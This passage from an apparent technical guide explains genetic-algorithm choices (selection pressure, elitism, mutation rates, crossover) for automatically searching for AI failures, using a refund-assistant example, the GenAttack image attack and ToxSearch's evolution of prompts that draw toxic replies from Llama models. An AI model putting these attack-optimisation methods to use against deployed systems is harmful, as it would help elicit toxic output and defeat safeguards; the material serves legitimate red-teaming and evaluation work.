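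Proportional selection also depends on arbitrary features of the scoring scale. If the judge graded from 100 to 112 instead of 0 to 12, the expected number of places for the scenario with 9 critical settings right would be 109/106 = 1.03. Proportional selection can't use negative scores, such as those *GenAttack* produces, until somebody converts them. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb's approximation of the takeover time is N ln N − 1, or about 195 generations for a population of 50. Testers can speed up takeover by rescaling the scores, but then they have to choose the scaling.

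Rank selection avoids the problem by sorting the population and assigning places by rank. Goldberg and Deb show that linear ranking has the same expected result as a tournament of size 2 when it gives the best individual two expected places and the worst none. They also describe a tournament with weaker selection, in which the better of two individuals wins only with probability p. The best individual then gets 2p places on average, which also matches a form of linear ranking.

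Unlike ranking, a tournament needs no sorted list, so separate machines can each run their own tournaments. This saves little when the scores already exist, since sorting 50 numbers takes almost no time compared with running 50 conversations. The advantage is much greater when the judge can compare two tests but cannot grade them reliably.

### Keeping the best test

None of these methods guarantees that the best test survives. Even if it becomes a parent, crossover and mutation may make all its children worse. Elitism prevents this loss by copying the best individual, or the best few, unchanged into the next generation. With one elite, the refund search breeds 49 new scenarios per generation. The elite needs no new conversation if the tester trusts its earlier score, though that score may have been lucky.

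Anand's search usually has 17 individuals, and three tournaments supply all the parents for a generation. The best individual enters each tournament with probability 2/17, so in about 69 per cent of generations it is not a parent. The search also copies one elite into the next generation, so the best individual can compete again even if it was not chosen as a parent.

Other designs keep more candidates. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) evolves candidate solutions written by a language model. It carries the top 25 per cent forward unchanged, also creates mutated versions of them, and discards the bottom 25 per cent. *HypoEvolve* scores parents and offspring together and keeps the best.

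Survival rules add selection pressure beyond that from choosing parents. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, which creates one child at a time and removes the worst member of the population. Even when Genitor picks parents regardless of score, copies of the best individual at first multiply by about 2.7 per generation. When it also favours good parents through linear ranking, the factor reaches 7.4, more than a tournament of size 7 achieves in a population of 50. Goldberg and Deb suspect that Genitor needed large or multiple populations because this pressure caused premature convergence. A tester who already lets only the best tests survive should therefore keep tournaments small.

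### What Rudolph proved

Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, analyzed how keeping the best individual affects a genetic algorithm in the very long run. His canonical algorithm, which has no elitism, works on strings of bits, selects in proportion to fitness, and flips each bit with a fixed probability between 0 and 1. By his definition, an algorithm converges if the probability that the current population contains the best possible individual approaches 1 as the number of generations grows without limit.

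The proof models the run as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one, with the entire population as the state. Because mutation can flip any combination of bits, any population has a nonzero, though possibly tiny, probability of turning into any other in one step. The population therefore keeps losing and regaining the best individual forever, so the probability that it contains that individual never approaches 1, and the canonical algorithm does not converge.

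Rudolph then adds one storage place for the best individual found so far, which crossover, mutation and selection do not change. Mutation still eventually produces the best possible individual, but now the algorithm cannot lose it, so the probability that the algorithm holds it approaches 1. His theorem does not cover elites that also breed. For those he refers to earlier proofs by Eiben, Aarts and Van Hee and by David Fogel, and he notes that breeding from the elite helps the search in some cases and hurts it in others.

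The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long the search will take. If every scenario in the refund example has all 12 critical settings wrong, mutation can fix one in a single step only by flipping all 12. At a mutation rate of 1 in 20, the probability of that is 0.05^12, or about 2.4 in 10^16. With 50 children per generation, the average wait is about 80 trillion generations, whereas running every possible scenario takes about a million conversations. Graded scores shorten the wait enormously, but the theorem applies equally with or without them. Rudolph writes that the property is "not of practical interest", because one can list all the solutions in a finite space.

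Random search that saves its best test has the same guarantee, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a genetic algorithm. The condition about mutation can also fail when a language model rewrites prompts, because nobody can be sure that its rewrites can reach every wording. The theorem doesn't cover any wording that the rewrites can't reach.

A tester who logs every conversation already has Rudolph's storage place, so a failure stays on record even if its test is dropped from the population. The practical reason to use elitism is to keep a promising test available as a parent.

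### When the judge compares instead of grading

In a tournament, the judge only has to pick a winner, not score each candidate. This suits language models, whose grades are often too coarse to separate two good candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers in two ways. It gave both answers the same grade in 59.8 per cent of pairs when it graded each separately from 0 to 100, but declared a tie in only 3.9 per cent when it compared them directly. If a tie counts as half right, grading picked the better answer, according to reference scores, 60.5 per cent of the time, and direct comparison did so 80.6 per cent of the time.

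Goldberg and Deb's formula converts these percentages into selection pressure. If the better of two tests wins with probability p, the best test gets 2p parent places on average, which is 1.2 with the grades, 1.6 with the comparisons and 2 with a perfect judge. The conversion is rough because the comparisons' accuracy varied, from 66 per cent when the answers were close in quality to 94 per cent when they were far apart. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer. In a stricter check with four candidates, comparing did not always help.

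These judges are less suited to larger tournaments. Banarse and colleagues showed Gemini between 2 and 12 images at once and asked it to choose the best, shuffling the order 20 times. It favoured the earliest images and, with 12, seemed to overlook some of the later ones. They tried six ways of arranging the prompt, but even the best left a bias towards certain positions whenever there were more than two images, so they used tournaments of size 2. A tester who wants stronger selection pressure can build a tournament of size 4 from three comparisons, as in a knockout competition, but larger tournaments need more judge calls. Fifty tournaments of size 2 need 50 comparisons, as many calls as grading 50 tests, while fifty of size 7 need 300.

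The advantage of comparing may be smaller than Landesberg's figures suggest. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparisons of research papers agreed better with human scores because they placed papers better on the scale, not because they ordered them better. Tournaments use only the order, so if the same holds for judging failures, a tester can grade each test once and run the tournaments on those grades.

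Comparisons can also be unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated the same comparisons 50 times on 29 tasks, using two small, now older OpenAI models as judges. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts disagreed with the majority for that pair, and one of the two models significantly favoured whichever answer came first. It took an average of 11 votes to reproduce the 50-vote majority 95 per cent of the time. This was a hard test because the paired answers were deliberately close in quality, but a population late in a run also contains many similar candidates.

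Eleven votes per tournament would require 550 judge calls per generation, and most tournaments don't need that many votes. A random wrong verdict only weakens selection pressure somewhat, as in Goldberg and Deb's tournament, where the better candidate wins with probability p. A judge's preference for the first position is easier to handle because the program can randomise the order. Repeated votes are more useful when the algorithm chooses an elite, because a mistake there can persist for many generations.

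Some judges also have cyclic preferences, such as preferring test A to B, B to C and C to A. No test is then the best, and the survivor depends on which tests are compared. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that pairwise judgments are more stable than absolute scores, but that such cycles undermine any ranking built from those judgments. *HypoEvolve* and *OpenDeepThink* combine many comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each candidate a strength. A candidate of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. *OpenDeepThink* compares each candidate with only four others, so 50 tests need 100 comparisons instead of the 1,225 needed to compare every pair. The model turns contradictory verdicts into a single ranking, but no ranking is correct if the judge's preferences are truly cyclic.

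*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) uses no ranking and compares only a parent with its child to decide which survives. This is enough to run a search, but it doesn't establish whether the winning conversation shows a failure, because one conversation wins even if the assistant behaves well in both. The tester therefore needs a separate pass/fail rule, and a fixed reference for judging whether the tests improve between generations. *HypoEvolve* gets its reference by aligning each generation's scores with the surviving candidates' earlier scores.

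### The sizes language models choose

Testers increasingly let a language model write the search code, so the model may choose the tournament size. In *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI*, Hernandez, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models to choose and write a selection function for programs that evolve formulas to fit data. Each model did this 126 times without access to the research literature. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and the open-weight gpt-oss 20b wrote tournament selection every time. GPT-4o always used size 3, gpt-oss 20b used size 3 in 118 of its 126 functions, and GPT-4.1 mini always used size 7. GPT-5 mini wrote tournament selection only 16 times, always with size 7.

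All four had the same task, so the choice between 3 and 7 came from the model's tendencies rather than the problem. For the population of 500 that Hernandez and colleagues used, the takeover formula gives 7.3 generations with tournament size 3 and 4.1 with size 7. For the refund example's population of 50, it gives 4.8 and 2.7.

GPT-5 mini mostly used another method, ε-lexicase selection, which goes through the data points in random order and at each one keeps only the candidates whose results are close to the best. A candidate that does well on only some points can therefore become a parent despite a poor average. When GPT-5 mini also had access to research papers, it used this method every time, and on six formula-fitting problems its selection functions generally beat tournaments of size 3. A tester could try ε-lexicase selection when each individual runs on many inputs, as in the work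 of Hyun and colleagues. A tester who stays with tournaments should set k explicitly, because a default of 7 leaves a population of 50 with little variety after three generations.

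## What should mutation change, and how often?

Selection only copies what the population already contains, so after a few generations with a large tournament, mutation becomes the main source of new gene values. The tester must decide how often mutation changes a gene and, if the genes aren't binary, how large each change should be.

### The usual rate of one gene per child

The standard operator goes through a new individual gene by gene and changes each gene with the same probability, the mutation rate. For a genome of L genes, the usual rate is 1/L, which changes one gene per child on average. In the refund example, with its 20 genes, that is a rate of 0.05. Individual children vary a good deal around the average. At rate p, the probability that exactly j genes change is

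C(L, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(L − j),

where C(L, j) is the number of ways to choose j genes out of L. At a rate of 0.05, mutation leaves 36 per cent of children unchanged, alters one gene in 38 per cent and alters two or more in 26 per cent. At a rate of 0.2, it alters four genes on average and leaves only about 1 per cent unchanged.

A child that mutation leaves unchanged can still be a new test if crossover mixed two different parents. Late in a run, when the parents are nearly identical, such a child probably repeats an earlier conversation. The program can then look up the old score, or redraw the mutation until at least one gene changes.

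A high mutation rate tries new settings sooner but breaks up combinations that work. If a scenario has 9 of the 12 critical settings right, mutation leaves all 9 intact with probability 0.95^9 = 0.63 at a rate of 0.05, and 0.8^9 = 0.13 at a rate of 0.2. The table shows how often a mutated child has more or fewer correct settings than its parent.

| Correct settings in the parent | Better child, rate 0.05 | Better child, rate 0.2 | Worse child, rate 0.05 | Worse child, rate 0.2 |
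|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| 9 | 9% | 10% | 33% | 69% |
| 11 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 41% | 87% |

At the start, the higher mutation rate produces more improvements because an average scenario has only six correct settings that mutation could undo. The advantage is almost gone at nine correct settings, and at eleven the lower rate is clearly better.

Selection has to make up for the good combinations that mutation breaks. In tournaments of size 2, the best scenario is chosen as a parent twice on average. Leaving crossover aside, at a mutation rate of 0.05 about 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 of its children keep all nine settings, so the combination spreads. At a rate of 0.2, the average is only 0.27, and the combination soon dies out. Even tournaments of size 7, which choose the best scenario 6.6 times on average, raise that figure only to 0.88, still less than one copy. Elitism would save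 one copy, but most of its children would still be worse than their parent.

### Where the rule of 1/L comes from

The recommendation goes back at least to Mühlenbein's *How Genetic Algorithms Really work* (1992) and Bäck's *Optimal Mutation Rates in Genetic Search* (1993). Bäck studied a search that repeatedly mutates a single string of bits and keeps the better version. On three simple scoring functions, he found that a rate of 1/L is generally a good choice, but that varying the rate during the run helps in some cases.

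Bäck also found that the standard binary code for whole numbers can hamper the search. Suppose four on/off genes encode the number of days since a purchase. Seven is 0111 and eight is 1000, so going from seven to eight requires flipping all four genes, which happens once in 160,000 mutations at a rate of 0.05 per gene. In a Gray code, which orders the bit patterns so that neighbouring numbers differ in one position, the same step happens about once in 23 mutations. A tester can avoid the problem by storing the number as a single gene and having mutation add or subtract a small amount. For an unordered gene, such as the customer's language, mutation can pick any other value.

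In *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA*, Witt (2011) proved that a mutation rate of 1/L, where L is the number of genes, is optimal for the (1+1) EA on linear scores, in which each gene adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. The (1+1) EA is the simplest evolutionary algorithm. It has one parent and creates one mutated child per step, which replaces the parent unless the child scores worse.

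The simplest case is a score in which all genes count equally. At a rate of 1/L, a mutation flips one particular gene and no others with probability (1/L)(1 − 1/L)^(L−1), which is at least 1/(eL), where e ≈ 2.718. If s genes are still wrong, the chance of fixing one of them is therefore at least s/(eL), and the average wait is at most eL/s tests. Adding up the waits from s = L down to s = 1 gives roughly eL ln L tests. Witt showed that the leading term is the same for every linear score, even if one gene outweighs all the others combined. With such a score, a mutation can fix that gene, break many others and still count as an improvement.

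For a rate of c/L, the expected number of tests is about

(e^c / c) × L ln L,

which is smallest at c = 1. Doubling the rate costs 36 per cent more tests and halving it costs 21 per cent more. Quadrupling it, which means a rate of 0.2 in the refund example, takes five times as many tests, whereas a quarter of the usual rate takes not quite twice as many. A tester who is unsure should therefore err on the low side, at least when the score is close to linear. The formula is for long genomes and is only a rough guide for 20 genes.

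"Optimal" here means best among algorithms that create new tests only by flipping each gene independently. For 20 genes, eL ln L is about 163 tests, but flipping the genes one at a time and keeping the improvements solves the refund example in 21 tests with a perfect judge. The best rate also depends on how many genes matter. Only 12 matter in the refund example, so the chance of fixing the last wrong setting is highest at a rate of 1/12, where it is 3.2 per cent. At 1/20 the chance is still 2.8 per cent, so the tester loses little by not knowing which genes matter.

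*How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* proves that adding crossover changes the best mutation rate, even when all genes count equally, and makes flipping several genes at once more useful. A mutation that brings no gain by itself can help later, when crossover combines it with another.

### Occasional large jumps

Doerr, Le and colleagues argue in *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) that the usual rate may be overfitted to such easy problems. Their test case is the jump function, whose score rises with the number of correct genes until only m are wrong, then drops sharply and stays low until all are correct. A search that keeps only improvements gets stuck just before the drop and can escape only by flipping exactly the m wrong genes in one step.

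The refund assistant could behave like this if it became more careful once 10 or 11 of the critical settings were right. Scenarios with nine right would score higher than those with 10 or 11, so the search would have to get the last three right at once. At a mutation rate of 0.05, the chance of that is 0.05^3 × 0.95^9, or about 1 in 12,700 for each child. Random search does better, with a chance of 1 in 4,096 for each test. At a mutation rate of 0.2, the chance is 1 in 930 for each child.

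Doerr and colleagues prove that the best fixed mutation rate for the (1+1) EA on a jump of m genes is about m/L. By their formulas, the algorithm runs about 15,000 times as fast at this rate as at 1/L when the genome is long and the jump is eight genes. But if the rate is off by even a small constant factor, the running time increases by a factor that grows exponentially with m, and a tester has no way of knowing m beforehand. More generally, Kelley (2026) reports that for any constant mutation rate, even one above 1/2, some fitness function has a best fixed rate arbitrarily close to it, so no fixed rate can be right for every problem.

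As a remedy, Doerr and colleagues propose drawing a new mutation rate for each child. The program picks a whole number a between 1 and L/2, with probability proportional to a^(−β), and mutates at rate a/L. They call this distribution heavy-tailed because large values remain fairly common. With L = 20 and β = 1.5, half the children get the usual rate of 0.05, 18 per cent get 0.1, 10 per cent get 0.15, and 1.6 per cent get the maximum of 0.5.

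| Mutation | Fixing the last wrong setting | Fixing the last three at once | Chance of the triple fix in 900 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.05 | 2.8% | 1 in 12,700 | 7% |
| Rate 0.2 | 1.7% | 1 in 930 | 62% |
| Heavy-tailed, β = 1.5 | 2.4% | 1 in 2,560 | 30% |

The last column assumes that the search spends 900 of its 1,000 conversations mutating scenarios with nine correct settings. The heavy-tailed operator is never the best in the table, but it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which kind of problem they have. Compared with the usual rate, it is about a seventh less likely to fix a single setting and five times as likely to make the triple fix.

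In experiments by Doerr and colleagues with a gap of eight genes, the heavy-tailed operator was at least 2,000 times as fast as mutation at the usual rate at every genome length they tried between 20 and 150. But jump functions are designed to require large jumps, and real scores may contain few such gaps. Doerr and colleagues also cite doubts from earlier work on continuous variables, where large jumps seem to help only if they stay within a few dimensions that contain the good solutions, because otherwise a long jump can go wrong in too many directions. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) extends the idea to an algorithm with crossover, which draws its mutation rate, crossover setting and number of children at random in every round.

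### Rates that adapt, and the example of GenAttack

A high mutation rate helps early in a run but does damage near the end, so an obvious idea is to start high and lower the rate during the run. Doerr and colleagues call this a common belief, though few applied studies acted on it at the time. The proven gains on simple problems are modest. On a score that counts correct genes from the left and stops at the first wrong one, the (1+1) EA needs about 0.86 L² tests at the usual rate, 0.77 L² at the best fixed rate and 0.68 L² when the rate falls optimally as the score rises.

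GenAttack, the 2018 image attack introduced earlier, was an early use of a falling rate against neural networks. Mutation adds a random amount to some of the colour values, and two numbers control it: the mutation rate ρ, and the range α, which is the largest change as a share of the permitted maximum. For large pictures, Alzantot and colleagues set

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9^q) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9^q),

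where q goes up by one each time the best individual has failed to improve for 100 generations in a row. Mutation thus starts by changing half of the genes, and each plateau makes the changes 10 per cent rarer and smaller. The rate reaches its minimum after 16 plateaus, or 1,600 generations without progress. The median successful attack on a large picture took 11,081 queries, which is about 1,850 generations with the population of six that Alzantot and colleagues recommend. In a run of that length, the rate could fall all the way only if most generations had brought no improvement.

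These rates are far above 1/L. Even GenAttack's fixed rate of 0.05 for small pictures of handwritten digits changes about 39 of the 784 pixels in each child. The proofs behind 1/L are about on/off genes and don't show what rate is best for small adjustments to thousands of pixels.

GenAttack's other addition for large pictures reduces the number of genes. It evolves a coarse grid of changes and enlarges it to the size of the picture, so one gene shifts several neighbouring pixels. This rules out many fine patterns of noise but gives a small population far fewer values to search.

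Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, the gradient-estimating method mentioned earlier, and with a version of GenAttack without either addition. The query counts are medians over successful attacks.

| Target | ZOO | Plain genetic algorithm | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2,118,222 queries, 98% success | not reported | 996 queries, 100% success |
| Small colour pictures | 2,064,798 queries, 93.3% success | not reported | 804 queries, 96.5% success |
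| Large pictures | 2,611,456 queries, 18% success | 97,493 queries, 100% success | 11,081 queries, 100% success |
| Large pictures, classifier trained to resist attacks | 3,584,623 queries, 6% success | 163,995 queries, 93% success | 21,966 queries, 95% success |

Together, the falling rate and the coarser grid cut the number of queries by a factor of about nine on the ordinary classifier and seven on the hardened one. The table doesn't separate their effects, but in another comparison the falling rate needed fewer queries than the fixed rates that Alzantot and colleagues tried. The falling rate didn't contribute to the biggest savings over ZOO, which came from experiments on digits and small pictures that used a fixed rate.

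ZOO was also a weak baseline. Two newer methods that estimate gradients with fewer queries, AutoZOOM and one by Ilyas and colleagues, needed 13,099 and 14,737 queries on the large pictures, although AutoZOOM altered the pictures more. Most of the reduction in queries relative to ZOO was therefore possible without a genetic algorithm. According to Dong and colleagues, later evolutionary attacks moved towards using fewer queries and less feedback. Some use CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns from its successful candidates which genes to change together.

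*Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) studies the opposite response to a plateau, flipping more genes when the search has been stuck for long enough. The algorithm also sometimes draws a larger number of flips from a heavy-tailed distribution, in case the increase comes too slowly. On jump functions with several solutions beyond the gap, this combination can be faster than either technique alone.

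When a search stalls, either lowering or raising the mutation rate can help. A lower rate helps when large mutations keep breaking a nearly finished test, such as one that is missing a single refund setting. If no small change raises the score, for example because three settings must change at once, the search needs a higher rate. The plateau looks the same in both cases, which is a reason to mix small and large mutations throughout the run.

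### When a language model does the rewriting

When the individual is a whole prompt, the program can mutate it by giving a language model an instruction such as "rephrase this". The result is usually fluent, unlike the word-by-word replacements that turned "waste of time" into "debris of time". A language model can also use information that random mutation doesn't use, such as which earlier tests came closest to a failure.

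The tester loses control over the size of the change, because such an instruction has no equivalent of a mutation rate of 0.05. A rewrite may replace a single word or drop the detail that made the test work. The tester can measure the change afterwards, for example by counting altered words, and reject rewrites that change too much, but generating the rejected ones still takes compute. STELLAR avoids part of the problem because ordinary mutation changes the listed features and the language model only writes the sentence.

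A language model also tends towards familiar answers. In *Evolutionary thoughts*, Jimeno Yepes and Barnard (2025) evolved small programs that transform lists of numbers. For some mutations, they showed a language model the examples on which a program had failed. They noticed that these mutations made the population less diverse, so they used the language model less often, kept the other mutations random, and added the model's programs to the population without removing any. Some of the model's programs were invalid, so they allowed up to three retries. They don't report measurements of the loss of diversity, but mixing random and informed mutations is an easy precaution.

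Refusals are a further problem in safety testing, because a model trained to avoid harmful text may decline to write the test.

### What ToxSearch found about its operators

*ToxSearch*, published in November 2025, compares ten ways of mutating a prompt. It also has two crossover operators, one of which uses a language model to merge two prompts. Compressed versions of the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the new prompts and served as the system under test. Each of ten runs started from the same 100 harmful questions and lasted 50 generations. In each generation, the program picked two or three parents and applied every mutation to each of them.

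The table shows how often the writer's output was invalid and how often a child entered the elite, the group with the highest toxicity scores. An output was invalid if the writer refused, didn't produce a question or ignored the instruction.

| Mutation | Invalid | Elite, share of all attempts | Elite, share of valid new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt modelled on the ten most toxic so far | 44% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
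| Replace a word with its opposite | 5% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 13% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Blank out a word and fill the gap | 28% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Negate a key term | 18% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Translate into Hindi and back | 20% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Add a harmful theme | 39% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Add typing errors | 54% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Paraphrase | 40% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Change the style | 41% | 2.5% | 4.1% |

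The paper recommends small word changes as the most dependable use of a budget and advises using the first operator in the table sparingly. The evidence for small changes is strongest on avoiding invalid outputs. Invalid rates differed significantly for 34 of the 66 pairs of operators after correcting for multiple comparisons. Only one pair differed significantly in reaching the elite, and it included a crossover operator. Ten runs were therefore too few to rank the mutations by how well they find toxic responses.

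The figures also give some reason to doubt the advice against the first operator. Even with 44 per cent of its output invalid, its prompts reached the elite more often per attempt than those of any other operator. The paper describes such large rewrites as high in variance, but the change in toxicity had a standard deviation of 0.11 for this operator, 0.12 for synonyms and 0.13 for paraphrases, so the variation in score depended little on the size of the edit. The first operator's children scored 0.18 below their parents on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the other mutations. But the paper measured that drop from the best of the ten example prompts, which is a harder standard than a single parent picked at random from its group.

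With every operator, children scored lower on average than their parents. The refund table shows the same pattern for any parent scenario that is already better than average. Mutation produces many worse scenarios and a few better ones, and the search progresses only because selection keeps the better ones. The invalid rates reflect the model writing the scenarios as much as the operators. A different model might refuse less often, and a tester with another goal, such as finding wrong refund promises, would probably meet fewer refusals.

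*ToxSearch* then tested whether prompts evolved against one model also work on others. It sent each of the 437 distinct elite prompts once to each of six other small open models. The prompts averaged 0.342 on the 0-to-1 toxicity scale against the original model and between 0.158 and 0.240 against the others, a drop of 30 to 54 per cent. Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest average of the six, followed by Mistral 7B at 0.208. The highest single score on each model ranged from 0.399 to 0.543, so some prompts kept much of their effect.

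Transfer to Qwen was much stronger than to the two Llama 3.2 models, which averaged 0.158 and 0.193. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that transfer was strongest within the Llama family. The Llama models also refused far more often. The 3B version declined 43.9 per cent of the prompts and the 1B version 25.6 per cent, while none of the four models from other families declined more than 1.1 per cent. A model's refusal training seems to have mattered more than its relation to the original model.

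Part of the measured drop may come from how the prompts were selected rather than from the change of model. *ToxSearch* selected the 437 prompts for their high scores, each based on a single response, and where a prompt had several scores it kept the highest. Some of those scores were probably high by chance, so the same prompts might well have averaged less in a second test on the original model. The paper also gives no scores for the 100 starting questions on the other six models, so its results don't show how much of the remaining toxicity came from evolution and how much from questions that were harmful to begin with.

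## Does crossover help when two tests are combined?

Mutation changes one test at a time, while crossover combines parts of two tests into a new one. Crossover helps only if each parent has a useful feature that the other lacks and the child inherits both. The chance of that depends on how the operator divides the genomes and how different the parents still are. Crossover is also harder with text, because half of one message may make no sense next to half of another.

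### Two ways to divide 20 genes

Single-point crossover cuts both parents at one of the 19 gaps between genes and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Uniform crossover tosses a coin for every gene to decide which parent supplies it. The table shows both methods applied to the same two refund scenarios. In the single-point case, the cut falls after gene 8. In the uniform case, the first child gets genes 1, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 15, 17 and 20 from the first parent and the rest from the second, and the second child gets each gene from the other parent.

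| Scenario | Genes 1 to 20 |
|---|---|
| First parent | 1101 0110 1001 1100 0101 |
| Second parent | 0111 1010 0011 0110 1001 |
| Single-point, first child | 1101 0110 0011 0110 1001 |
| Single-point, second child | 0111 1010 1001 1100 0101 |
| Uniform, first child | 1111 0010 1011 0100 0001 |
| Uniform, second child | 0101 1110 0001 1110 1101 |

These parents differ at 10 of their 20 genes, the average for two random scenarios. Neither single-point nor uniform crossover can change the genes they share. Single-point crossover can produce 18 new scenarios from this pair, while uniform crossover can produce 1,022. Two of the 19 possible single-point cuts only return copies of the parents.

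The operators also differ in which genes they keep together. If two genes are d places apart, single-point crossover separates them with probability d/19. Two-point crossover, a common variant, swaps the genes between two cuts, so it separates two genes when exactly one cut falls between them.

| Position of the two genes | Single-point | Two-point | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 1/19 (5%) | 2/19 (11%) | 1/2 |
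| Ten places apart | 10/19 (53%) | 10/19 (53%) | 1/2 |
| First and last | always | never | 1/2 |

The gap widens for larger groups. Single-point crossover keeps three neighbouring genes together 89 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for uniform crossover. If the three genes are the first, tenth and last, single-point crossover always splits them, while the rate for uniform crossover is still 25 per cent. A split does no harm when the other parent has the same values for those genes.

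Single-point crossover suits encodings in which related genes are neighbours. A tester who suspects that an expired deadline matters mainly when the customer asks for a refund should put those two features side by side. If the tester doesn't know which features work together, the order is arbitrary, and uniform crossover at least has the same chance of separating any pair.

Eshelman argues that certain highly disruptive crossover operators search more effectively. He combines uniform crossover with elitist selection, restarts and "incest prevention", which stops very similar parents from mating. Because children compete with their parents for places in the population, a bad child wastes one evaluation but doesn't displace a good parent.

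### The schema theorem and the building-block hypothesis

The usual case for crossover rests on two ideas about schemas that go back to Holland. A schema is a pattern that fixes some genes and leaves the others open, with a star for each open gene. In a genome of four binary genes, 11** covers the four scenarios that begin with two ones. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) explain in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that one can think of a genetic algorithm as searching schemas implicitly, because each scored scenario provides a little evidence about every schema it matches. A scenario with 20 genes matches 2^20 schemas.

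The schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many scenarios will match a schema after one round of fitness-proportional selection, single-point crossover and mutation:

expected number ≥ n × (f/F) × (1 − c × d/(L − 1)) × (1 − p)^o.

Here n is the number of scenarios that currently match the schema, f is their average score, and F is the average score of the whole population. The algorithm crosses a share c of the parent pairs and mutates each of the L genes at rate p. The schema fixes o genes, and the first and last of these are d places apart.

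Take a schema that fixes three neighbouring critical settings of the refund example correctly. With the 0-to-12 judge, its scenarios average 7.5 in the first generation, compared with 6 for the population. If the algorithm crosses every pair and mutates at a rate of 0.05, the bound is

1.25 × 17/19 × 0.95^3 ≈ 0.96

matching scenarios for each one now. Without mutation it would be 1.12, and if such an advantage lasted, the number of matching scenarios would grow exponentially. If the three settings are at genes 1, 10 and 20, the bound is zero. The true expectation is higher in both cases, because the formula counts only losses. It leaves out scenarios that crossover or mutation newly turns into matches, and it assumes that every cut through the pattern destroys it.

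Crossover therefore appears in the theorem only as something that breaks good patterns, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. The argument for crossover is the building-block hypothesis, which says that it joins short, high-scoring patterns into longer ones that score higher still. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem. In 1992, Mitchell and colleagues called the belief that genetic algorithms beat simple hill climbers on a wide range of difficult problems a "folk theorem" without firm theoretical grounding.

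### The Royal Road experiments

They designed a scoring function, called a Royal Road function, to suit the hypothesis as well as possible. It scores strings of 64 on/off genes, divided into eight blocks of eight. A complete block, with all eight genes on, earns 8 points, and an incomplete one earns nothing. In the first version, each adjacent pair of complete blocks earned another 16 points, each complete half of the string another 32 and the whole string another 64, for a maximum of 256. They expected crossover to combine blocks into pairs, then pairs into halves, then halves into the whole string.

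The early results were consistent with the hypothesis. With a population of 128, Mitchell and colleagues' genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string with crossover and 1,022 without it. A hill climber never found the string within 256,000 evaluations.

Then they removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, and the search took fewer generations, 427, although they had expected it to slow down without these intermediate rewards. With the bonuses, the first string to complete two adjacent blocks scored 32, while strings with one block scored 8, and within a few generations its descendants made up almost the entire population. Wrong genes elsewhere in that string spread with the completed blocks, an effect known as hitchhiking. Blocks that other strings had already completed became rare or disappeared, and the search had to find them again.

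A refund judge with one large jump in its scale could have the same effect. The first scenario to make the jump would spread its other settings through the population, whether or not they were right.

In the follow-up, *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers on a function that rewards only the eight blocks. Random-mutation hill climbing, which keeps one string, flips one random gene and accepts the change unless the score falls, needed 6,179 evaluations on average, while the genetic algorithm needed 61,334. The other two hill climbers failed in every run. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute the difference between the climbers to how they handle equal scores. The two that failed moved only when the score rose, so they got stuck wherever no single flip completed a block.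 The successful one could keep moving among strings with equal scores until it completed the next block.

How fast could a genetic algorithm be on this problem? Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised version that draws fresh random strings, recognises every complete block and instantly copies new ones into a saved string. A given block is complete in one random string out of 256, so collecting all eight takes about

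256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) ≈ 700 strings.

The same kind of calculation gives about 6,500 for the hill climber, close to the observed figure. The idealised algorithm is about eight times as fast on eight blocks because each random string is a new attempt at all eight, while each gene the hill climber flips affects only one. It can't be used in practice because the blocks have to be specified in advance. The real genetic algorithm took almost 90 times as long as the idealised one, partly because hitchhiking made its strings too similar to count as separate attempts.

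To come closer to the ideal, a real search needs a large population and selection strong enough to keep completed blocks but slow enough that no gene takes the same value in almost every individual. These requirements conflict. For instance, more mutation restores variety but breaks blocks. Mitchell and colleagues tried a better balance on a string of 128 genes, with 500 individuals and much smaller steps in the score. The genetic algorithm then reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the hill climber, though neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations.

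The successful climber would also be a strong competitor in the refund example. Suppose the 12 critical settings form four blocks of three and the judge awards a point only for a complete block. By similar arithmetic, a climber that flips one random gene at a time and accepts ties would find the fault in roughly 100 conversations, a tenth of the budget. The climber needs to accept ties to succeed, which takes a one-character change in most programs.

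### Replacing one parent with a stranger

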